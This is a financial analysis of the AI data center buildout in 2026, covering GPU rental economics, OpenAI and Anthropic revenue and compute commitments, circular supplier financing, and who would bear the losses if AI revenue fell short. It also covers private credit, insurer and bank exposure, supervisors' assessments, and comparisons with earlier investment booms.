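At current rents, new chips earn more than the $3.45 an hour they need. Sarı's index put the median list price for the newest GPUs at $5.45 an hour in November 2026, though large customers usually pay less. But GPUs launched between 2020 and 2023 rented for only $1.60. If a new chip's rent fell steadily from $5.45 to $1.60 over five years, it would average about $3.53, barely above the required $3.45.

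Some of the new data centers will run ordinary websites and business software, so AI doesn't have to earn the whole $650 billion. If conventional servers make up two-sevenths of the new computing at half the cost, as assumed earlier, ordinary cloud business would bring in about a fifth of the required revenue, or $130 billion, and AI would have to earn the other $520 billion.

*The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (Storm, 2025) cites a JP Morgan estimate that the AI industry needs revenue of $650 billion a year for a 10% return. This matches the figure above only by coincidence, because JP Morgan assumes more construction: 122 gigawatts, costing $5–7 trillion. The $650 billion is 10% of $6.5 trillion, so it may leave out the cost of replacing the chips. The method above would give about $1.1 trillion a year for 122 gigawatts.

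Storm also cites the consulting firm Bain, which estimated that AI companies would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 and would probably fall $800 billion short. On that estimate, they would still earn $1.2 trillion, more than twice the $520 billion they would need based on Moody's total.

If each dollar spent has to earn 22 cents a year, the $7 trillion that S&P expects six companies to spend would have to earn about $1.5 trillion a year, and a $10 trillion buildout would have to earn about $2.2 trillion.

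### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

The two largest independent AI companies had combined revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate. The OpenAI figures below come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), and the Anthropic figures come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The first-quarter figures are calculated from later results.

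| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Together | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | about $4.7 billion | about $5.7 billion | $10.4 billion | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $18.3 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $27.0 billion | $8.7 billion |

Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and it added fewer dollars than before. OpenAI's growth sped up enough to make up the difference.

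OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter and spent more than $2 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, but its adjusted profit, which excludes stock-based pay and charges for an employee donation program, was 15% of revenue. It blamed the operating loss mainly on short-term computing contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. It spent about $5 billion on the short-term contracts in the quarter, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

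Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures aren't fully comparable. Anthropic counts the full amount of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer paid a cloud company $100 for a model and the cloud company kept $20, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI might report $80.

This difference mattered to investors in October. The Financial Times reported on 8 October that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, compared with the figure of about $70 billion that had been circulating. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), investors got the higher figure by adjusting OpenAI's revenue upward to compare it with Anthropic's. Shares in two of OpenAI's suppliers fell that day, CoreWeave's by 8% and Oracle's by 6%, although OpenAI had not lost any customers.

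### Counting each dollar once

Cloud companies report far more revenue than AI companies, but adding the two together would count some money twice. Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 of that for computing. Anthropic and Amazon report $160 of revenue between them, but only $100 came from a customer outside the industry.

Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, 55% more than a year earlier, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). That is an annual rate of $672 billion, slightly more than the $650 billion a year needed to cover Moody's $3 trillion. But most of this revenue pays for existing data centers, so the increase, about $240 billion a year, is a better measure.

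The total includes some double counting because Synergy Research Group, which compiled it, now also counts OpenAI and Anthropic as cloud providers. The effect is small, since Anthropic has 2% of the market and OpenAI about 1%.

Investors also paid for some of the increase in cloud spending. OpenAI's customers covered just under half of its costs, and the remaining $10.9 billion had to come from investors, lenders or savings. Even if OpenAI had spent all of that on cloud computing, it would be less than a fifth of the $60 billion by which the quarterly cloud market grew over the year. Counting other loss-making start-ups would raise the share, but most of the growth probably came from paying customers.

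Amazon's and Alphabet's cloud businesses are growing fast enough to support the two companies' spending. The revenue figures are from Haranas (2026), *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*.

| Company | Planned capex, 2026 | Annual revenue it has to earn | Cloud revenue added in a year, at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $48 billion | $52 billion |
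| Alphabet | about $200 billion | $43 billion | $62 billion |

This test is generous because some of the new revenue pays for electricity and staff. On the other hand, Amazon's capex includes robots and satellites, and Alphabet also uses its data centers for search and advertising. Operating profit is somewhat reassuring. It rose by $6.4 billion at Amazon's cloud unit and $7.5 billion at Google's, about half of the extra revenue at each. But a company doesn't start depreciating a data center until it is in use, so most of the cost of this year's construction will reduce profit later.

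Amazon is also spending much more cash than it earns, with free cash flow of negative $42.4 billion over the previous 12 months, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects its cloud sales to grow 40% in each of the next two years, which would roughly double them to about $360 billion a year.

### Order backlogs

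A backlog is the revenue a company expects from contracts it has already signed. CoreWeave's was $132.5 billion at the end of September, about double the figure nine months earlier (Sean, 2026, *Revenue Backlog vs RPO*). Oracle's had reached $664 billion (Moadel, 2026, *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B*). Oracle's cloud revenue was $11.6 billion in its latest quarter, so its backlog equals about 14 years of cloud revenue at that rate.

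Backlogs are weak evidence of demand because they come from so few customers. According to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which tracks signed contracts for AI computing, OpenAI had agreed to buy $730 billion and Anthropic $672 billion. Microsoft came third with $71 billion. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts equal 13 years of their combined revenue at the third-quarter rate. Nearly half of Oracle's backlog depends on OpenAI's ability to pay.

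A supplier also must build the capacity before it can collect the money. Cape Fear Advisors found that the AI cloud start-up Nscale held commitments worth 3,133 times its annual revenue.

#### Anthropic's $895 billion

Anthropic's commitments are easier to examine because it published its finances in October to prepare for a public share sale. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The total excludes another estimated $150–175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

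Anthropic has to pay much of this even if it doesn't need the computing. That includes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). AIStockWire classed $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. Anthropic can leave any of the three cloud contracts if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the problem.

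Anthropic looks able to cover the first year's payments. The $70 billion due is about the same as its current annual revenue of $68 billion, and it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The other $825 billion is harder to judge without a payment schedule. Spread evenly over ten years, it would be about $83 billion a year, but over five it would be $165 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's current revenue.

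Anthropic has committed to long computing contracts, but its customers can leave at any time, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic expects the contracts to replace expensive short-term computing, which would raise its profits if demand keeps growing. If demand falls, the contracts would deepen its losses.

### Why the revenue may arrive

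Anthropic has already made one large bet that paid off. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt for the plan, much of it arranged before revenue rose sharply. By May 2026 annualized revenue had passed $47 billion.

Besides the $34.5 billion for chips that Broadcom helped arrange, developers borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity. The neocloud Fluidstack rents the buildings and provides the space to Anthropic. Google supports the debt by promising to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay to end it. Even with that support, the Lake Mariner debt carries 7.75% interest.

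Epoch AI concluded that a shortage of financing is unlikely to be the first limit on AI computing. This conclusion is about whether lenders will provide money, not whether customers will repay it. Broadcom guaranteed most of the chip debt, and Anthropic was growing unusually fast, so its experience is limited evidence of what would happen to a weaker borrower.

Revenue doesn't have to keep growing exponentially. If OpenAI and Anthropic together kept adding $8.7 billion of quarterly revenue each quarter, their annual revenue would rise by about $560 billion by the third quarter of 2030, even as their quarterly growth rate fell from 32% to less than 6%. That is more than the $520 billion that AI has to earn, but the companies also have to pay for staff, research and sales. If 60% of the new revenue went to data centers, it would cover about $330 billion, leaving $190 billion for other AI businesses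 to provide.

The revenue needed to cover Moody's $3 trillion seems achievable, since the hyperscalers sell their own AI products and also use AI to improve their advertising. The same revenue would fall far short of the $2.2 trillion a year that a $10 trillion buildout needs.

### Why it may not

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argued in December 2025 that AI revenue would never catch up. He expected customers to pay little for unreliable products, Chinese competitors to push prices down, and the cost of running the models to rise faster than sales. Storm relied partly on estimates by the writer Ed Zitron that OpenAI had spent more than $12.4 billion running its models on Microsoft's cloud over seven quarters, while taking in at least $6.8 billion in revenue.

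The 2026 results contradict much of this. OpenAI's revenue grew almost 50% in the third quarter, while its adjusted costs grew about 24%, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion. If both rates continued, OpenAI would break even after about four more quarters. But its revenue would have to reach about $50 billion a quarter, and its losses are still growing in dollars.

Storm also underestimated how much ordinary users pay. He wrote that 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, which he put at about 4 million people, had subscriptions costing at least $20 a month. But 5% of 800 million is 40 million, and at $20 a month they would pay $9.6 billion a year. He thought OpenAI earned only about $3 billion from all paying ChatGPT users, including businesses.

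He was right about price competition. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credited OpenAI's recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts", and Anthropic said price reductions and discounts had lowered its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Anthropic's slowdown could also be an early sign that its market is becoming saturated, though one quarter isn't enough to tell.

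#### Suppliers that fund their customers

Some of the demand for AI computing comes from deals in which suppliers help finance their customers' purchases. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, even if nobody outside the industry has bought anything.

Storm listed several such deals from 2025. Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to lease millions of Nvidia's chips. The chip maker AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of chips and, as part of the deal, gave it the right to buy about 10% of AMD's shares for a penny each.

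PIMCO, the largest buyer of Meta's Hyperion bond, argued that this kind of demand can sustain construction for a time but can't prove that the construction was worthwhile. In the late 1990s, telecom equipment makers lent money to their customers, which made demand look stronger than it was. Internet traffic kept growing, but more slowly than companies had built for, and many of those companies failed.

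The evidence from 2026 mostly points to real demand for Anthropic's products. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had raised $141 billion from investors by late October and still had $131 billion, so customers had paid for nearly all of its computing. The concern is stronger for OpenAI, whose customers cover less than half of its costs. Some of the two companies' customers are technology firms or start-ups that spend investors' money, and neither company's revenue figures show how many.

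### Do efficient models need fewer data centers?

If a new model does the same work with half the computing, customers have to use it twice as much to keep the same data centers busy. So far, usage has grown more than enough to offset such efficiency gains.

Storm's figures show that a query can cost more even as tokens get cheaper. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a word or part of one. The price fell 98%, from $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to about $0.40 in August 2025. But a typical business query grew from about 220 tokens in 2021 to 22,000 in 2025, because newer models work through a problem in many steps before answering. At those prices, the cost of a query roughly doubled, from 0.4 cents to 0.9 cents.

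Storm treated the extra tokens as a reason AI companies would lose money, but those tokens also increase demand for data centers. Both can be true if an AI company charges a fixed monthly fee and its customers use more computing than the fee covers.

Anthropic's price cuts are a poor test of whether lower prices increase use, because they reduced its revenue by only about 3%, from what would have been about $17.6 billion, and demand was already rising quickly. OpenAI's revenue jumped when it made larger cuts, but it released better models at the same time. The rise in rents for older GPUs is stronger evidence, because rents would have fallen if efficient models had left computers idle.

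That could change if efficiency improves faster than customers find new uses for AI. PIMCO also saw the opposite risk, that slow progress could leave companies with data centers built for uses that never appear. It warned that many optimistic forecasts assume data centers will be busier than any have yet been on a large scale. In the example above, a GPU that needs to earn $3.45 per rented hour when customers rent it 70% of the time would need to earn $4.83 if they rented it half the time.

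## Who loses if the revenue does not come?

If AI revenue falls short, shareholders in technology companies will probably lose far more than lenders. Among the lenders, private credit funds and their investors would lose money first, and banks have more protection. Each group's losses are hard to estimate because many of the loans are private and many depend on the same few companies.

### Moody's 40% scenario

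On 21 January 2026, nine days after Moody's forecast $3 trillion of investment, Bloomberg covered a second Moody's report, on what might happen if investors lost confidence in AI. Analysts led by Vincent Gusdorf described a scenario in which AI-related companies lose 40% of their value within months, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI ‘Contagion Channels’ Show Huge Economic Risk If Bubble Bursts* (2026). They did not call the market a bubble.

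The full story in ThinkAdvisor gave two possible triggers: a weak earnings report from a large AI company, and growing doubt that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic will generate much cash.

A profitable company can still pay its rent if its share price falls, but a company that loses money needs new investors to pay its bills. Moody's noted that AI start-ups received more than half of all venture capital in the first half of 2025. OpenAI still runs at a large loss, so without new money it would have to buy less computing.

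A fall in share prices also hurts investors who have borrowed against their shares. Suppose an investor pledges $100 million of AI shares for a $50 million loan, and the lender requires the loan to stay below 60% of their value. After a 40% fall the shares are worth $60 million, so the loan can be no more than $36 million. The investor has to repay $14 million or pledge more shares. Investors who sell shares to raise the cash push prices down further. (This example and the others below are not from Moody's.)

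Private credit funds played a large part in the scenario. Moody's expected their managers to renegotiate loans to avoid defaults and to stop lending to new borrowers, which could leave a developer with a half-finished building. The funds' losses might stay hidden for a while, because private loans rarely trade and many funds don't update their valuations to match market prices.

Hidden losses give investors a reason to leave early. Suppose a fund reports $10 billion of assets that are really worth $9 billion. If some investors withdraw $500 million at the reported price, the remaining investors own $8.5 billion of assets that the fund values at $9.5 billion, and their loss has grown from 10% to 10.5%. Funds that allow withdrawals usually limit them, and Moody's warned that heavy demand for withdrawals could lead some funds to suspend them. Moody's said the collateral "may have lost substantial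 value" by the time a fund reopens.

That danger applies to only part of the market. Most private credit funds lock up their investors' money for about four to eight years, Aldasoro and colleagues noted in their bulletin for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

Outside the credit markets, Moody's expected pension funds to lose money on shares, especially since many have moved into index funds, which automatically hold the largest technology companies. American consumers might spend less because they felt poorer. Microsoft and Alphabet's credit would suffer little, and they could use the slump to buy AI start-ups cheaply.

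Moody's warned in November that more of the risk is passing from the technology giants to lenders. This can happen even in a healthy market, as the giants rent more buildings from companies that borrow to build them. According to 金融界, Moody's was particularly concerned about smaller cloud companies and AI developers that depend on outside funding. That funding would become more expensive if investors lost confidence.

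### The order of losses

When demand falls, the tenant usually loses money first. If Microsoft rents a data center and can't find customers for the computing, it still owes the rent, so its shareholders bear the loss and the building's lender gets paid. The lender is at risk only if the tenant fails, or if the tenant leaves at the end of the lease while the owner still has debt.

Suppose the developer of the $2.6 billion site in the earlier example put in $520 million, mezzanine lenders $520 million and senior lenders $1.56 billion. The tenant fails soon after the building opens, nobody replaces it, and the lenders force a sale. The table shows who loses next, leaving out unpaid interest and legal costs.

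| Sale price | Developer loses | Mezzanine lenders lose | Senior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.1 billion | $500 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $1.8 billion | $520 million | $280 million | Nothing |
| $1.3 billion | $520 million | $520 million | $260 million |

The senior lenders lose money only if the building sells for less than 60% of its cost.

Many of the lenders are private credit funds, which often borrow from banks. Suppose a fund holds $10 billion of loans, paid for with $6 billion from its investors and $4 billion from a bank. If the loans lose half their value, the investors lose $5 billion, or 83% of their money, and the bank can still get all its money back. If the loans lose 70%, the investors lose everything and the bank loses $1 billion.

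A typical fund would not come close to that. Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI-related companies accounted for only about 5% of the average private credit fund's loans. Even if all of those loans became worthless, the investors in this example would lose $500 million, about 8% of their money, and the bank would lose nothing. Funds that specialize in AI pose a greater risk to the bank. The bank may demand repayment when a fund's loans fall in value, which protects the bank but forces the fund to sell loans at low prices.

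In a system-wide stress test that he described for Chicago Booth, Stefan Hepp estimated that a severe fall would cut the value of AI-linked shares by $10–14 trillion but cause only $60–140 billion of lasting credit losses. Lenders would therefore lose about 1% as much as shareholders, or less. Hepp calls the share figure an illustration and not a forecast.

The credit losses are still large relative to the debt most likely to produce them. Hepp counted about $545 billion of AI infrastructure debt, excluding the hyperscalers' own bonds. If all the losses fell on that debt, lenders would lose 11% to 26% of it. The debt is also growing, so the same percentages would mean larger losses in a year or two.

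In Hepp's analysis, private credit funds and specialized AI infrastructure funds lose money first. Their investors are mainly pension plans and endowments, along with life insurers owned by private equity firms. Traditional insurers and pension funds tend to hold safer debt, so they would lose less in the end, although the market value of their bonds could drop sharply in the meantime.

#### When an insurer fails

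Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, argues that the public could end up paying for some of the losses. Some private equity firms own both a private credit business and a life insurer, and Dayen says they put bad loans into the insurers. If a life insurer becomes insolvent, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders. The funds collect the money from other insurers, and many states let those insurers recover part of it through lower taxes.

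Dayen's article in *The American Prospect*, a magazine of political opinion, describes something that could happen. An insurer holds many other assets, so losses on data center debt alone would have to be very large to make it insolvent. The guaranty funds also pay each policyholder only up to a limit.

In June the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which sets standards for American insurance regulators, was examining the credit risk of insurers' data center investments and whether the ratings on those investments were reliable, according to Lucas (2026), in *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure*. Regulators let an insurer hold less capital against a highly rated bond, so if the rating is too generous, the insurer has too little money set aside when the bond defaults.

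### Why separate loans can fail together

Lenders normally reduce risk by making many loans, expecting a few to fail and the rest to be repaid. This works poorly when the loans depend on the same tenant.

Suppose a fund makes ten equal loans, each on a building with one tenant and each with a 5% chance of default. If the tenants are unrelated, the chance that five or more loans default is about one in 16,000. If one company instead rents five of the buildings, those five loans default together. Each loan still has a 5% chance of default, and the fund still loses half a loan on average, but the chance of five or more defaults rises to about one in 20.

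Hepp described an institution that owns a hyperscaler's shares, a data center fund, a private credit fund that lends to computing companies, and an insurer's infrastructure-backed securities. The institution would probably list these as four separate types of asset, but all of them could lose value if demand for AI computing fell.

OpenAI is the most important example. In January, Moody's considered its growing presence a rising credit risk. About half of Oracle's contracted future revenue depends on OpenAI. If OpenAI bought only half of what it has promised to buy, Oracle would lose roughly $160 billion of that revenue, or about three and a half years of its cloud revenue at the latest quarterly rate.

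Oracle's landlords might be the next to lose money, because Oracle would have much less revenue to pay rent with and its credit is already close to junk. If a fund held several loans on buildings that Oracle rents for OpenAI's use, all of them would become riskier at the same time. Owners of Oracle's bonds would also lose money, as would shareholders in the chip makers that expected orders from OpenAI.

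The damage depends on why OpenAI stopped paying. If it lost customers to Anthropic, Anthropic would need more computing and might rent the same buildings. It already relies on expensive short-term computing, so it could probably use some of the space. If customers were buying less AI from everyone, the buildings would have no obvious tenant.

Some events could hurt all the American AI companies at once. Hepp gave two examples from July 2026, when a Chinese laboratory released a free model that performed almost as well as the leading American ones, and US lawmakers proposed letting the government shut down the most powerful models. Either development could weaken demand for paid computing, which could hurt a lender even if it had spread its loans carefully among tenants.

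### What supervisors have measured

The Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability report put the largest American banks' exposure at "close to $1 trillion", Lichtenberg reported. That covers large technology companies, data center developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit vehicles and utilities. The banks would lose only a small part of this in most downturns. Some of the borrowers, such as Microsoft, are among the safest in the world.

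The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (BDCs) and other private debt vehicles, rather than banks, held most of the riskier debt. BDCs are American investment funds that lend mainly to small and medium-sized businesses, and many sell shares to individual investors. The finding agrees with Hepp's order of losses, in which banks tend to get paid first.

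The Fed called the banking system sound and resilient, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), and it checks large banks' exposures in its annual stress test. Banks' capital, which absorbs losses before depositors are at risk, was close to a record high, according to 樊's *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (2026). But hedge funds had borrowed more relative to their own money than at any time since the data began in 2013. Hedge funds that have to repay loans quickly can turn a moderate fall in prices into a large one.

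Supervisors' other figures mostly measure how much companies have borrowed, not how much lenders could lose.

| Supervisor | What it measured | Amount | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, January 2026 | Private credit owed by AI-related companies | More than $200 billion | Almost 8% of private credit |
| Federal Reserve, November 2026 | Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, to October | More than $680 billion | About 31% of investment-grade bonds from nonfinancial companies |
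| Federal Reserve, November 2026 | Public debt outstanding for advanced computing | More than $1.1 trillion | |
| Bank of England, November 2026 | AI-related bonds from hyperscalers, all of 2026 | More than $305 billion | About 8% of investment-grade corporate bonds |

The Bank of England's figures come from Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank's 8% differs from the Fed's 31% because the Bank counted only hyperscalers' bonds, while the Fed included other borrowers and compared technology companies' bonds only with those of other nonfinancial companies. The Bank's percentage implies a total market of about $3.8 trillion, so it probably compared the hyperscalers with companies worldwide.

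The share that the Fed puts at 31% was less than 6% in 2023. A pension fund that buys a broad mix of new corporate bonds is therefore lending far more to AI than it was three years ago, perhaps without having decided to.

Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that the BIS figure for private credit to AI companies could also grow, reaching $300–600 billion by 2030. They found that AI companies paid an average of 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate on these loans, almost the same as the 6.1 points that other borrowers paid. Lenders therefore seemed to treat AI companies as ordinary borrowers, while shareholders were paying for extraordinary growth. They concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating future cash flows.

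A third explanation is that both groups could be right. A lender earns the same interest whether a company grows tenfold or merely survives, so high hopes for growth don't have to lower the interest rate. But a company with such uncertain prospects should have a higher chance of failing, and a margin of 0.1 points is very little compensation for that risk.

#### How worried are the supervisors?

European supervisors seem more worried about how the money is lent than about any one borrower. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that share prices depend on very ambitious earnings expectations. It added that suppliers fund some of their own customers, which makes it hard to tell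 how much demand is real.

The Fed thought large companies that have guaranteed smaller ones' debts could absorb the losses and protect the financial system, according to 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*. But the guarantees could also increase the damage, because the large companies would have much more to lose than their balance sheets show.

Fed governor Michael Barr said the lack of information could make a sell-off worse, because "it is hard to know where risk resides". Investors who can't tell which funds hold bad loans may pull out of all of them.

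In September and October the New York Fed surveyed 23 people at banks, funds and advisory firms, and 87% named AI as a major risk to the financial system, up from 50% of 20 people in the spring. The sample is small, and the respondents were also thinking of risks such as AI-driven cyberattacks, so the result is weak evidence of concern about data center loans in particular.

New York Fed president John Williams said in the summer that he didn't see "a bubble kind of situation", according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). He said he was not as worried about the borrowing because companies with high earnings were managing it. That describes Alphabet well but not CoreWeave, and it became less true of the hyperscalers during 2026 as their spending overtook their cash flow.

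Lenders also have some protection from the advance leases that reassured Moody's in January. These leases give them several years of income even if AI disappoints, provided that the tenants survive and the leases last as long as the debt.

### The share falls of autumn 2026

Late 2026 brought a partial test of Moody's scenario. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of American shares with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). The main index of chip company shares fell further, losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). That is more than half of the 40% fall in Moody's scenario.

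The bond market hardly reacted at first. The best measure is the spread, the extra interest a company pays above the rate on government bonds. The Fed reported that investment-grade spreads had changed little since its previous report, while high-yield spreads had widened slightly. The Fed's data end on 28 October, before the worst day for shares. But on 4 December, S&P Global Ratings still considered spreads unusually narrow, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026).

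New deals also continued, including a mortgage bond that Blue Owl was preparing in November for a data center that Amazon leases. But that deal would be one of the last to run into trouble, because Amazon is such a strong tenant.

Weaker borrowers had a harder time than stronger ones, and their problems began before the November sell-off. Some data center owners had to offer higher interest rates in September, and CoreWeave's bonds were already under stress in October. S&P expected weaker borrowers to pay more to borrow in 2027 and to lose access to the market sooner than others, but it thought a complete halt in lending was unlikely.

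Part of Moody's scenario has already happened on a small scale. By late October, BDCs' prices had fallen, the funds were limiting withdrawals, and investors were taking out more money than they put in. Data centers are probably not the main reason, since Hepp wrote that investors in these funds have worried mostly about loans to software companies, which exceeded $500 billion at the end of 2025. But a fund short of cash because of its software loans has less to lend to data centers.

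So far, large falls in share prices haven't spread far into credit. In late November, the Bank of England also found only limited spillovers between markets. Hepp had predicted that strong companies would first pay slightly more to borrow, and even that has barely happened.

This doesn't show that lenders would be safe if the revenue failed to arrive, because during the autumn OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue was still growing quickly and the tenants were still paying. Share prices may also fall further. The Bank of England thought they still looked high by some measures, according to 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026).

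### Railways, telecoms and other booms

AI investment in 2025 was smaller, relative to the economy, than several earlier investment booms. Aldasoro and colleagues put American spending on data centers and chip factories at about 1% of GDP in mid-2025. That share was similar to the shale oil boom of the 2010s and half the size of the rise in technology investment during the 1990s. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's mining boom in the 2000s were more than five times as large as the AI spending, relative to their economies.

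Spending has grown a great deal since then. Torsten Slok of Apollo said last summer that the data center buildout was still less than half the size of the American housing boom, which peaked at 6.6% of output. Apollo helps finance AI chips, so it has an interest in reassuring investors. Van Nieuwerburgh forecasts that the buildout will average 3.6% of output through 2032, which is more than half the housing boom's peak.

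Booms of this kind have usually ended badly for the economy. In the year after the earlier ones ended, growth was more than 1 percentage point lower on average than during the boom. The sharpest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, even though it was one of the smaller ones. Data centers and chip factories have added about 0.4 points a year to American growth. That contribution comes from spending more each year than the year before, so most of it would disappear if spending merely stopped rising. (The true figure may be smaller, because the United States imports some of the equipment.)

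Railways were a successful technology, but many of their investors lost money. PIMCO blamed timing, because companies built the lines years before there was enough traffic to pay for them. Lenders suffered too. In 1873 the American bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it couldn't sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway, and a financial panic followed. Banks that lend for data center construction would face a similar problem if investors stopped buying the long-term debt that is supposed to repay them, though today's banks have far more capital and many other sources of income.

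The telecom boom of the late 1990s is a closer match. The Fed said investment in the current cycle could soon exceed that boom's. PIMCO found that hyperscalers' capital spending is growing faster, relative to their assets, than telecom companies' did, but takes up a smaller share of their operating cash flow. PIMCO, itself a large lender to the AI boom, considered it "more disciplined and far more financeable".

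The comparison is less comforting for anyone lending against chips. Fiber-optic cable from the 1990s still worked years later, when internet traffic had caught up. Hepp noted that it became indispensable, even though the financing arrangements of many of its first owners collapsed. A company that bought cable cheaply from a bankrupt owner could wait for demand to grow. Buildings and power connections can also sit unused until demand grows, but they make up only a third of the cost of an AI campus. A GPU bought in 2026 will probably be worth very little by the mid-2030s, even if nobody has used it. A glut of chips would also end sooner than a glut of cable, because companies could stop replacing old chips and the surplus would shrink within a few years. That would help the owners of the buildings more than the lenders who had paid for the chips.
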